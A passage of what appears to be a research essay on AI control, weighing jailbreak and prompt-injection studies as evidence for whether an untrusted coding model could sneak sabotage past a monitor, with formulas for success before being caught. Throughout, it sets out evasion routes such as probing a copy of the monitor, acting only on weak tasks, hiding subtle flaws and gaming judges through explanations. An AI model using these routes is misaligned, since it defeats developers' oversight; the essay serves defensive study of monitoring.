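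Despite these results, looking across queries may still help a company that watches its own models. Sabolić and colleagues assumed that the attacker could spread queries over many accounts and that the defender had no account information. The defence could only group queries by their content, and the successful attacks exploited this. A company normally knows which model produced each output and on which task, so it can connect a model's outputs even when they look nothing alike.

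### What a defender gains by acting on flags

Acting on flags limits how much an attacker can practise. Boundary Point Jailbreaking used hundreds of thousands of queries, and even the image attacks designed to avoid flags set off dozens or hundreds of them. If its developer investigated after the first few flags, an untrusted model could not complete a search like these. A search that produced 6,600 flags would produce more than six times the roughly 1,000 moderate alerts that IT Brief UK reported for OpenAI's monitor.

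The benefit depends on what the developer does with each flag. If the developer only rejects the flagged work and asks the model to try again, the model loses little and gains one more bit of feedback. If an engineer recognises sabotage and the developer withdraws the model, it can't resume its attempts by opening a new account, as a banned user could.

Looking across a model's outputs helps when no single flag is convincing. Twenty code changes that are odd in the same way deserve a closer look, even if each one alone may be an honest mistake. An engineer could review them together, which would take less time than twenty separate investigations. But many copies of a model may work at once and set off flags for innocent reasons, so a few deliberate tests of the monitor could go unnoticed among them.

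A developer should therefore keep the outputs the monitor passed as well as those it flagged. In the slowest egg-dropping search, up to 99 of the 100 tests are unflagged, and someone who looked only at flags would find one isolated event. With a full record, an engineer who confirmed one act of sabotage could review the model's earlier work and might find the tests that led up to it and any sabotage the monitor had missed.

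## Repeated tries without feedback

The simplest attacker submits random variations of its input until one succeeds or the budget runs out, ignoring the responses to failed tries. Attackers usually do better when they can learn from their failures, so this one shows how much repetition achieves alone. An untrusted model that never saw its monitor's scores would be in a similar position, provided a failed try didn't end the attack.

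### The chance of at least one success

If each try has the same independent chance *p* of success, all *N* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the formula used earlier for contest attacks.

If *p* is 1% and *N* is 100, the chance that every try fails is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success. A run of 100 tries has one success on average, but some runs have several and others have none. For a 95% chance, the attacker needs 299 tries.

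The formula only works if the tries are independent. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that some of theirs were not. One of their jailbreaks always turned a given request into the same text, and they had set the target model to pick its most likely answer every time, so a hundred tries only repeated the first one. They then made the model's answers more random and ran the experiment again.

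They also tested LlamaGuard-3, an open model that screens prompts, with 100 harmful requests disguised as programming exercises. They sent each request 100 times with identical text. The filter passed every try for 10 requests, none for 86, and some for 4, so repeating the same text gained the attacker very little. When the researchers kept the disguise but reworded the request before each try, the number of requests that got a harmful answer at least once rose from 13 to 57.

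An untrusted model would likewise have no reason to resubmit code to a monitor that always gives the same code the same score. If the score varies from run to run, each resubmission is another chance to get past the monitor. Random variation therefore helps an attacker that resubmits the same code, even though it hinders attempts to compare the scores of different texts.

Randomness in a model's output can make a large difference to an attacker's success. SAGE is a defence that tells a model to assess a request for harm before answering it, so randomness affects the safety decision as well as the answer. On Llama-3.1-8B with SAGE, Zhang and colleagues' attacks succeeded on 59 of 100 requests with randomness on and 16 with it off. Without SAGE, the figures were 96 and 83.

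### Why the average misleads

Imagine two systems that each stop 99% of single tries. In the first, every task gives the attacker a 1% chance per try. In the second, one task in ten gives a 10% chance and the rest give none. The attacker breaks these shares of the tasks:

| Tries per task | Every task at 1% | One task in ten at 10%, the rest at zero |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
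| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 10% |

A test with one try per task can't distinguish these systems. The first is less secure against an attacker who has one particular task in mind and plenty of tries, while the second is less secure against an attacker who will settle for any task and can tell which ones are weak. That attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding on the first try and a 90% chance within 22 tries. An untrusted model might be this second kind of attacker, since many different harms could serve its purpose.

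Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast between two real defences on the model Gemma-2-9B. With SAGE, 99.8% of single tries failed, compared with 95.6% with LlamaGuard-3. But after 100 tries per request, the attacker had succeeded on 12 of 100 requests with SAGE and 10 with LlamaGuard-3. If every request had been equally vulnerable, the formula would have given about 21 with SAGE and 99 with LlamaGuard-3.

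LlamaGuard-3 let through 444 successful attempts, all on the same ten requests, about 44 on each. SAGE let through 23, about two on each of twelve requests. So the defence that looked almost twenty times better on single tries was no better against a persistent attacker. SAGE's count of twelve requests is noisy, because with so few successes it depends a lot on where they fall. When the researchers repeated a similar test, the count fell from 15 requests to 8.

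### Best-of-N and its power law

Hughes, Price and colleagues (December 2024) tested this kind of attacker in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* by trying up to 10,000 random variants of each of 159 harmful requests, with changes such as odd capital letters and scrambled spelling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain text, 41% within 100 random variants, and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 89% within 10,000 variants.

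Most of the successful texts were not reliable jailbreaks. When the researchers resubmitted them, they worked only about 30% of the time, and the models could not distinguish them from the failures. Over 500 tries, random changes still succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeating the unchanged text did.

Hughes and colleagues found that the results roughly followed a power law:

−log(success rate) = *a* · *N*^(−*b*)

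The success rate is the share of requests for which at least one of *N* tries succeeds, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to each model. The larger *b* is, the faster the success rate rises with more tries. If *b* is 0.3, ten times as many tries halve the left-hand side, so a success rate of 25% becomes 50%. Another tenfold increase takes it to 71%, and another to 84%.

A developer could use such a curve to estimate how often an attacker who can make more tries would succeed. Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the success rate after 10,000 tries for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio). They were consistently too low for the most vulnerable models, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety estimate.

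When a task counts as broken if any of many tries succeeds, the grader's mistakes also add up. If a grader wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless answers as harmful, 39% of tasks will seem broken after 100 tries even if none are. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every apparent success by hand. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, two automated judges graded the same answers, and one marked 41 of 100 requests as broken while the other marked 99.

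### Where the power law comes from

The power law is surprising because the formula for a single task predicts much faster progress. A task with a 1% chance of success per try has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of remaining unsolved after 1,000 tries. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that each individual request in the Best-of-N data did follow the formula. The slower curve appeared only in the average over requests.

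The power law appears because *p* varies so much between tasks. After 1,000 tries, the attacker has broken most tasks where *p* is well above 1 in 1,000, and the remaining tasks mostly have a lower *p*. With ten times as many tries, the attacker can break tasks that are ten times harder, and the gain depends on how many such tasks there are. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the average follows a power law with exponent *b* exactly when the density of tasks close to *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1). When *b* is below 1, this density rises as *p* approaches 0.

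This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with a success rate that rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the attacker broke every request to that model within the budget. There was no group of nearly unbreakable requests to slow the increase.

Small tests also give the worst estimates for tasks where *p* is near zero. If 100 tries at a task all fail, *p* might be zero, but it might also be 3%, since 100 tries with a 3% chance of success would all fail about 5% of the time.

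In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the prediction error from treating such tasks as safe. They made 100 tries at each of 159 requests and predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries. Their simplest method put each request's observed success rate into the formula, so it treated a request with no successes as unbreakable. Its predictions were off by 12.04 percentage points on average.

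They then assumed that *p* follows a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1 and allows for small chances the test missed. The average error fell to 1.66 points. For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, the true success rate after 1,000 tries was 92.6%. The simple method predicted 77.2%, and the Beta method predicted 89.4%.

Feng and colleagues also found that a model trained to write jailbreaks beat random text changes on the first try against GPT-4.1-mini, but the random changes were ahead by the fifteenth. A ranking of monitors based on single tries could also reverse after more tries.

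### The disputes of 2026

The Beta distribution implies a power law when *N* is large, but two later studies questioned whether it describes real data. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied a modified version of the method to their attack on SAGE. Some requests succeeded on nearly every try and many others only rarely, so the distribution had two peaks, which a single Beta curve could not match. On Llama-3.1-8B, the fitted curve gave a success rate of 55.3% after 100 tries, but the measured rate was 67.0%. The curve's prediction for 1,000 tries, 64.5%, was still below the rate measured after 100. The researchers drew no conclusions about larger numbers of tries.

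In *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026), Biroli argued that there is no fixed power law. He made 10,000 tries at each of 400 harmful requests. The exponent should stay constant under a power law, but it rose from 0.1 after two tries to above 2 after several hundred. Biroli's own model assumes fewer nearly unbreakable requests than a Beta distribution does, so the attacker's progress speeds up. He fitted both to the first 100 tries on two Qwen models and used them to predict the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000 tries. His model's predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta model's by 1.7 to 1.9.

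Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually changes to exponential progress. Biroli attributes this to short lists of requests. Once the attacker has succeeded on nearly every request on a list, the curve depends on the hardest one, and a single request follows the exponential formula. A longer list would delay the change.

Neither study settles the matter. Zhang and colleagues used a different fitting method from Feng and colleagues, and a different attack from those Feng and colleagues had modelled. Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly added noise to a model's internal representation of the text, which an outsider can't do. In a human check of one model's answers, only 14% of those his main automated judge had flagged were harmful, though his predictions held up about as well with a stricter judge.

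In all the studies, *p* varies widely between tasks. Their results differ for tasks where *p* is close to zero, but those tasks matter mainly to an attacker with thousands of tries. If an untrusted model can test its monitor only a few dozen times, it matters much more whether the monitor misses some kinds of sabotage one time in ten.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Even without an attacker, a deployed model may handle millions of queries, far more than its developer can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict failures at that scale from a small test. Each query has its own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, so the chance that at least one of *n* queries does so is

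1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

which is the earlier formula with a different *p* for each try. Much of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, and a test of 1,000 queries will probably miss the worst one in 100,000.

The method estimates the probability for every test query, for instance by sampling many answers to it, and keeps the ten highest estimates. It converts each to a score, −log(−log *p*), and plots the score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maxima, suggests the points will often lie close to a straight line. Extending the line to a share of 1 in 100,000 gives a forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries.

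Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries underestimated the probability 72% of the time.

They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) and asked it multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They forecast the highest probability that the misaligned answer would reach under any prompt, with an average error of 0.05. The error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. They caution that a model's multiple-choice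 answers may not match its behaviour in more open-ended work.

These forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues ensured this by dividing one pool of queries into test and deployment sets, and they considered only adversaries that don't adapt. Later work has kept the assumption. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts the worst case for unseen queries from the same pool, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains models so that such forecasts become more accurate, using random splits of one set of tasks.

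### An adversary that chooses its tries

A deliberate adversary can seek out rare outputs that random sampling would probably miss. Suppose that one in a million of the code changes a model might write contains sabotage that would get past the monitor. A model that wrote changes at random would have about a 0.1% chance of producing at least one of these in 1,000 tries, and a forecast based on how common they are would rightly put the risk that low. But a model that could identify such a change could write it on the first try, so the same forecast would understate its risk.

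A modest change in the attack can make a forecast useless. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 random variants per request to break 74% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 274 when they put a prepared text in front of each variant. Zhang and colleagues tested SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B. They broke 3 of 100 requests with 100 random spelling variants each, and 67 with the same number of tries when they disguised the requests as programming exercises. A forecast based on the spelling variants would have made SAGE seem close to unbreakable.

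An untrusted model could also spoil the test by behaving well whenever its input looked like a test. The developer would then fit a curve to harmless outputs, and extrapolating that curve would not reveal the sabotage.

Searching directly for a monitor's worst misses is more informative about a deliberate adversary than forecasting them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that a search for extreme failures shows where and how a model fails, but not how probable the failure is in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues similarly warn that a search can turn up failures too rare to matter in practice. That is a good reason to prefer forecasts for accidents, such as a coding model introducing a dangerous bug by mistake. But the rarity of these failures is little comfort if the model is looking for them. Jones and colleagues also note that a search that finds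 no failures may have looked in the wrong place.

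## How the two threat models differ

Any search for a monitor's worst misses has to assume an attacker with particular skills and access. The injection and jailbreak experiments assumed several different attackers, and none of them closely resembles an untrusted model:

| Case | Goal | Control | Prior knowledge | Query budget | Feedback | Cost of a failed try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search against filters | One set action by the agent | One planted text | The action wanted | Up to 800 per scenario | The agent's replies and actions, the filter's verdict and score | Computing time |
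| GPT-Red | One set action by the agent | One tool response or a few files | The user's latest message and the original text | A limited number of tests | Up to a full transcript with probabilities | Computing time |
| Public contest | One set action, with no sign of it in the reply | Part of one outside source | The conversation so far and the exact action wanted | About 272,000 tries in total | The agent's response, and scores for submitted attacks | The contestant's time |
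| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | A forbidden question that passes a classifier | Text placed before the question | Little about the classifier | 660,000 to 800,000 | One bit | A flag, but no ban on the test accounts |
| Best-of-N | A harmful answer | The whole prompt | None needed | Up to 10,000 per request | None used | Computing time |
| Untrusted model facing a monitor | Real harm in work that looks ordinary | The whole output | Possibly a lot about similar models | Few or none | Perhaps only whether the company accepted the work | Investigation, possibly withdrawal |

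The last row assumes that the company keeps its monitor's scores private and investigates flagged work. If the company sent flagged work back for another try, or used the scores in training, the model would have more attempts and better feedback.

### Making a reader act, or giving it no reason to

An injection has to make a system do something it wouldn't otherwise do. If the email assistant ignores the planted text, it summarises the inbox as usual and the attack fails. But to get sabotage past a monitor, an untrusted model needs only the low score that the monitor usually gives ordinary work, so the attack succeeds if the monitor notices nothing unusual.

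The untrusted model has an easier job than an injection attacker in one respect, because its output doesn't have to persuade anyone. Many injections fail because the agent reads them and carries on with its task, and those failures are weak evidence of how well a monitor would do.

The untrusted model's task is also harder in another respect, because its output has to do what the company asked for as well as cause harm, whereas an injection doesn't have to be useful. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, an attack scored only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's. But their main results count every attack that achieved the attacker's task, to match how the automated attacks were scored. GPT-Red's reward likewise depended on the attacker's goal and not on whether the user got what they wanted. A coding model that left the billing bug unfixed would draw attention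 to its change even if the monitor passed it, so some of the successes in these experiments would have been failures for an untrusted model.

To work, sabotage has to get a low score from the monitor, but it also has to cause harm. In most injection experiments, software checks right away whether the agent took the action. By contrast, a sabotaged change to billing software might sit unused for months, or another engineer might rewrite it.

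### When the author wants a good grade

Research on AI judges is the nearest public comparison, because an AI judge grades text written by the party that wants a good grade. Some scientists have added hidden instructions to their papers, often in white text, telling any AI reviewer to be positive. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues measured how well this works in *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025). They took 100 random submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, and hid an injection at the bottom of each paper's last page. Five AI models rated each paper three times on a scale from 1 to 10.

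Four of the injections were fixed texts copied from real manuscripts. In a second set of tests, an AI attacker started from one of two of these texts and revised it for up to three rounds, reading the full review after each. The table gives average ratings, using whichever injection worked best on each model:

| AI reviewer | No injection | Best fixed injection | Best revised injection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
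| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 8.94 | 9.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.06 | 9.86 | 10.00 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 6.97 | 6.99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.07 | 9.61 | 9.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.38 | 7.84 | 8.83 |

The fixed injections raised ratings without first being tested on the reviewer, but an author who couldn't test them would not have known which one to use. On Gemini, two of the four made almost no difference. After a few rounds of revision with detailed feedback, one of those two reached an average rating of 9.75. On GPT-5, the revised injections did no better than the best fixed one.

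The attack relied on text that people couldn't see, and a reviewing system that worked from images of the pages wouldn't have seen it either. By contrast, a code monitor and the engineer who checks its flags read the same code. If a coding model wrote an instruction to the monitor and the engineer saw it, the instruction would be strong evidence of bad intent. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) also reports that current models remain susceptible to injections in papers.

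An untrusted model would not need to give the monitor instructions if it could make bad work look good. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) comes closer to testing this. The researchers collected 800 records of AI agents doing tasks on the web, such as booking a hotel. Each record contained screenshots, the agent's actions and its written reasoning. Nine AI judges decided from each record whether the agent had succeeded. The researchers then rewrote only the reasoning and asked the judges again.

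In one example, the agent picked the wrong check-in date. The rewritten reasoning described the date as correct, and the judge changed its verdict from failure to success even though the screenshots showed the mistake.

The study calls it a false positive when a judge passes a failed task, which for a monitor would be a miss. False claims of progress raised this error rate by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. More confident wording without false claims typically added 5 to 10 points. Even the most resistant judges were affected, with the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rising by 7.5 points, from about 6% to 14%.

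The rewrites were not revised in response to the judges' verdicts, so these are close to first-try results and more relevant to a monitor than a success rate after 800 queries. A judge's accuracy on honest records also poorly predicted how well it resisted the rewrites, so a monitor that does well on ordinary work could still be easy to mislead.

Warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the increase in errors from 7.5 points to 3 for o4-mini and from 27 to 18 for GPT-4o. But judges that were harder to mislead often also rejected more tasks that agents had completed, much as a stricter monitor flags more honest work.

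The failures in this study were ordinary mistakes, and a judge that looked for evidence of them could usually find it. Deliberate sabotage would probably leave less evidence. On the other hand, several of the judges were small or are now dated. OpenAI's internal monitor runs on a much stronger model, and it reads both the agent's reasoning and its tool use, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). It can therefore check the reasoning against the actions, though this helps only if it does so.

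Researchers have also tested monitors directly on models attempting sabotage, and those tests are better evidence than any comparison with injections or judges.

### Why injection results may overstate the danger

An untrusted model may have few or no chances to test its monitor. That could matter a lot, because the trained attacker of Nasr and colleagues needed practice to beat Data Sentinel, the defence with a hidden key. For each defence it faced, the attacker received the section of the original paper that explained how the defence worked. Its first attempts against Data Sentinel were still simple texts that failed immediately. Partway through training, it found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them into an attack that exploited details of the defence.

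An attack is less likely to succeed without test queries, but how much less depends on the target. Fixed injections in scientific papers still worked on several reviewers without any test queries. GPT-5.5 also did about as well as human contestants when it wrote a single attack without access to the target.

Guessing which injection will work can also backfire. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad, et al., 2025) tested 15 fixed injections on 13 AI reviewers, using 200 papers for the open models and 50 for the commercial ones. The reviewers gave each paper a total score out of 35. The most effective injections raised the scores from Gemma 3, one of the most vulnerable models, by more than 13 points on average, but another injection lowered them by about 4. In the worst case across the open models, an injection changed 86% of decisions, while GPT-5's scores barely moved.

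Failures also leave a record. A hidden instruction stays in a paper whether or not it fools the reviewer. Zhou and colleagues cite a search of public preprints that found such instructions in 18 papers. A company with a full record of its models' work could search it the same way. Those instructions were blatant, though, and sabotage that resembles an honest bug would be much harder to find.

The consequences of discovery also matter. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access to it and used the failures to build new tests. If an untrusted model's failure led to the same response, the model would lose its access, and later models might be unable to use the same approach. The model would lose very little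 if the engineer mistook the sabotage for an ordinary error and just fixed it.

The developer can also change the monitor without telling the model. An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of direct injection that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, this class of attack now works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6. An untrusted model that had learned about a weakness in an earlier monitor would not know whether the current monitor still had it.

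Changing the monitor doesn't always help the developer. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on other versions of GPT, the attacks worked much more often on earlier GPT-5 models, in some cases nearly twice as often. A company that switched to an older model to save money might therefore end up with a monitor that is easier to fool. An unannounced change is most useful when the new monitor is at least as robust as the old one and the attack depended on details of the old one.

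### Why injection results may understate the danger

An untrusted model may be much more capable than its monitor. Kurakin and colleagues found that every agent they tested was less able to resist attacks as the attacking models became more capable. Panfilov and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that developers need to measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are, because those abilities make them better attackers.

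Greater capability alone may not be enough to defeat a weaker model. Wallace and colleagues had both GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red attack a coding agent that ran on a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, in ten data-theft scenarios. Both attackers could test their attacks and apply lessons from one scenario to the next. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress on the harder ones while GPT-Red continued. GPT-Red was trained from GPT-5.5, so the difference came from its training as an attacker. An untrusted model that had never practised evasion might also stop making progress, even against a weaker monitor.

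Injection experiments can't measure one of the main advantages of a more capable author, which is the ability to write something the monitor can't understand. An injection works only if the target understands it well enough to follow it, so the attacker gains nothing by making it too difficult for the target. A saboteur can gain from this, because a monitor will probably pass a code change whose flaw is too subtle for it to understand, however well it resists instructions in the text.

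An untrusted coding model also controls its whole output, including the code change, the comments and the explanation, whereas the injection attackers could edit only a small part of what their target read. The judges in *Gaming the Judge* made many more errors when only the explanation changed, so a model that controls everything could presumably mislead them more. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) reports that authors can game AI peer review without injected instructions, just by revising how a paper presents its work.

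An untrusted model should also not be able to change its monitor's instructions. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison in which attackers who could change the judge's instructions did better, by 15 percentage points on average, than attackers who could write only the text under review. Most coding models would be able to write only the text under review, but one that helps maintain the monitoring software might be able to change the instructions too.

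An untrusted model would also have the advantage of choosing when to act. Most injection experiments assign the attacker a scenario and a goal, while an untrusted model could do honest work until a better opportunity came up. The ten data-theft scenarios suggest how much this might help. GPT-Red's extra training helped only on the harder ones, so if an attacker needed just one success, it could have stopped after an easy scenario, and GPT-5.5 would have done about as well as GPT-Red.

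To use this freedom without testing, a model would have to recognise which tasks the monitor handles badly, whereas the attackers in that experiment found out by trying. However, more tasks give a model more opportunities, and OpenAI notes that the persistence of long-running models gives them more chances to take unwanted actions. The public contest can't show how much this matters, because it gave the agent only one turn to act.

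Finally, an untrusted model may know a lot about how similar models judge text. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* cites a study in which short phrases developed on small models reliably raised the scores large judges gave. Zhou and colleagues found that injections revised against one AI reviewer also worked on a different one. An attacker can therefore learn something useful about a judge without querying it.

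Such knowledge doesn't carry over to every model. The 15 injections that Sahoo and colleagues tested had large effects on Gemma 3 but almost none on GPT-5 or the open model Qwen3 30B. Hofer and colleagues' gibberish strings also failed on models from other companies. General knowledge improves an untrusted model's first guess, but the model may need feedback to determine whether its monitor is an exception.

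The developer has much more influence over the factors that make injection results look too pessimistic about monitors than over those that make them look too optimistic. It decides how many tries a model gets, who investigates flags and when the monitor changes, but it can't easily make the model less capable or remove what the model knows about other models. A developer that runs its monitor carelessly could therefore lose most of the protection that makes the results look too pessimistic, while all the factors that make them look too optimistic would remain.

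### How strong an attacker to assume

Security researchers disagree about whether to test a defence against the strongest attacker they can build or one with realistic access. Nasr and colleagues favour the strongest attacker. Following a long tradition in security, they assume that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in 24 hours shouldn't count as secure in the way good encryption does. They also recommend giving human testers full details of any defence.

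The record of published defences supports them, since most of the twelve they broke had stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests. Davies and colleagues similarly warn that weak automated attacks can give defenders false confidence. A test can show that a defence fails, but a defence may pass only because the attacks were weak.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) uses the more realistic threat model. It leaves out attacks that need to change the target model's standing instructions, since an ordinary user can't do that. It also gives competing attacks of the same type equal numbers of queries, because real attackers have to pay for queries and risk detection if they send many suspicious ones. This makes the comparison fairer, but a limit on queries is a crude way to represent the risk of detection, because an attacker flagged twice gets as many queries as one flagged a hundred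 times.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking shows how the two views can lead to different verdicts. Davies and colleagues note that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who might have fewer queries and less time. Such attackers would be unlikely to develop this attack themselves, so on the realistic view the classifiers may still serve their purpose. But the classifiers failed a test that Anthropic itself had set. The company confirmed that the attack would have counted as a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find weaknesses.

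What counts as a realistic attacker is also debatable. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red's threat model is that of a realistic attacker, and the limits on what GPT-Red can edit fit that description, but few outsiders would get such detailed feedback. Dziemian and colleagues call their contest results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, because contestants knew more than most real attackers would. But GPT-Red later did far better than people had in the same scenarios, so the results are an upper bound only for attackers no more skilled than the contestants.

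Worst-case testing also can't help much with choosing between defences. Nearly every defence fails when the attacker has an unlimited budget and a single successful attack counts as a failure. A company deciding between two monitors needs to know which one resists attacks better under the conditions it will actually face.

An untrusted model may have close to worst-case skill and knowledge but less access than any attacker in the injection experiments. It makes sense for a test to assume the worst about whatever the developer can't check, such as how well the model could hide a flaw if it tried. The test can use the real limits for queries, feedback and the response to flags, as long as someone has confirmed that they hold.

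Researchers have so far done little worst-case testing of AI judges, in which the attacker fully knows the defence. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), which assesses how robust AI judges are, leaves such attacks to future work.

It is also easy to misjudge what is realistic. In the billing example, the company might believe that its coding model cannot test the monitor because nobody shows it the scores. But if the coding model can send requests to the monitor's underlying model as part of its normal work, it can practise on a copy, and a test that allowed it no queries would be too lenient.

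## How much of a measured success rate carries over

Suppose the company with the billing software reads that attackers beat an injection filter in 75% of scenarios, and wants to know how worried to be about its own monitor. It could reasonably start by finding two success rates for the same target, one for attackers with no access to it and one for attackers with full feedback. An untrusted model would probably know more than the first group and learn less than the second.

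### From no access to full feedback

The experiments on injection supply several such pairs:

| Experiment | Target | Little or no access | Full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | PromptGuard with GPT-5 Mini | 0%, a public template | 75%, up to 800 queries |
| Nasr and colleagues | PIGuard with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0%, a public template | 71%, up to 800 queries |
| Wallace and colleagues | GPT-5.1 in the contest scenarios | 13%, people | 84%, GPT-Red |
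| Jain and colleagues | Two models in three scenarios | 0%, attackers with no history | 36%, the same attackers with their history |

The people in the third row saw how the agent responded, but GPT-5.5 did about as well with a single attack and no access. So 13% is a reasonable proxy for the low end.

The columns differ in more than access. In the first two rows the attacker also changes from an old template to a capable model, and in the third it gains a great deal of training. The PromptGuard row is not evidence about the filter, because both figures were the same without it. Only the last row holds the attacker and the number of tries fixed, and it is based on 36 matches in each condition. With so few matches, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%.

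Neither end of these ranges is a strict bound for a monitor. A public template is close to the weakest attack anyone would try, and a capable model's first guess could be much better. The untrusted model also doesn't have to persuade an agent. But getting working sabotage past a leading model may be harder than getting a sentence past a small classifier, so even a low injection figure could be too high.

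The high figure depends on who was attacking and for how long. When Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacking models, they had 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker found, though from three times as many matches. A stronger attacker could therefore exceed the high figure, while an untrusted model that gets fewer than 800 tries could fall far short of it.

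A range of 0% to 75% is too wide to be very informative. The company can get a better estimate by working out what happens after a failed attempt, which is where its situation differs most from the experiments.

### Succeeding before being caught

Let *p* be the chance that a single try succeeds, meaning that the output gets past the monitor and does the intended harm. Let *c* be the chance that a failed try gets the model caught, meaning that someone recognises the sabotage and the company stops the model. Each try then ends in one of three ways:

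- It succeeds, with probability *p*.
- It fails and the company catches the model, with probability (1 − *p*)*c*.
- It fails and nobody notices, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*).

In the last case the model is back where it started and can try again. So if *S* is the chance that it eventually succeeds before it is caught,

*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*S*

and solving for *S* gives

*S* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*)

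With *p* at 1% and *c* at 50%, the model's chance of succeeding before it gets caught is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.495), or about 2%. An attacker with the same 1% chance per try, but 100 tries and no penalty for failing, succeeds 63% of the time. The difference is large because the model averages only about two tries before it succeeds or gets caught.

The result depends heavily on *c*:

| Share of failures caught (*c*) | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 10% |
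|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 53% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

If a model has a small chance *p* of succeeding on each try, and the company catches each failure with probability *c*, the odds that the model succeeds before it is caught are roughly *p* to *c*. A model with a 1% chance per try has roughly even odds if the company catches one failure in a hundred, and will very probably succeed if the company catches only one in a thousand.

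As the top row shows, catching failures can't bring *S* below *p*, because the company can respond only after the first try has failed. If the first try has a 10% chance of success, only a better monitor can bring the risk below 10%.

### What it takes to catch a failure

A flag stops the model only if someone reads the flagged work, recognises it as sabotage, and persuades the company to act. Suppose people read 80% of flagged changes, recognise sabotage in half of those that contain it, and get the model stopped in 90% of the cases they recognise. Then *c* is 36%, and a model with a 1% chance of success per try eventually succeeds 2.7% of the time. If they mistake 90% of the sabotage they read for honest bugs, *c* drops to about 7% and the model succeeds 12% of the time.

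A more sensitive monitor may therefore not reduce *S* if reviewers can't read everything it flags. In the billing example, reviewers could read 100 outputs, and a threshold that flagged 100 caught 60% of the acts of sabotage, so *p* is 40%. If the reviewers recognise all the sabotage they read, *c* is 100% and *S* is also 40%. Lowering the threshold to flag 600 outputs caught 90% of the acts, which reduces *p* to 10%. But if the reviewers pick 100 of the 600 at random, *c* falls to one in six, and *S* is still 40%.

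If the reviewers read the highest-scoring outputs first, they would see six of the nine flagged acts, and *S* would fall to 14%. Both calculations assume that the company rejects the 500 flagged outputs nobody reads, nearly all of which are honest work. If the company let them through, lowering the threshold would achieve nothing.

To get the benefit of a high *c*, the company also has to stop all copies of the model after one confirmed case. Suppose 50 copies each attempt sabotage, and the company withdraws only the copies it catches. Each copy has a 2% chance of succeeding before the company catches it, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, the same as with 100 free tries.

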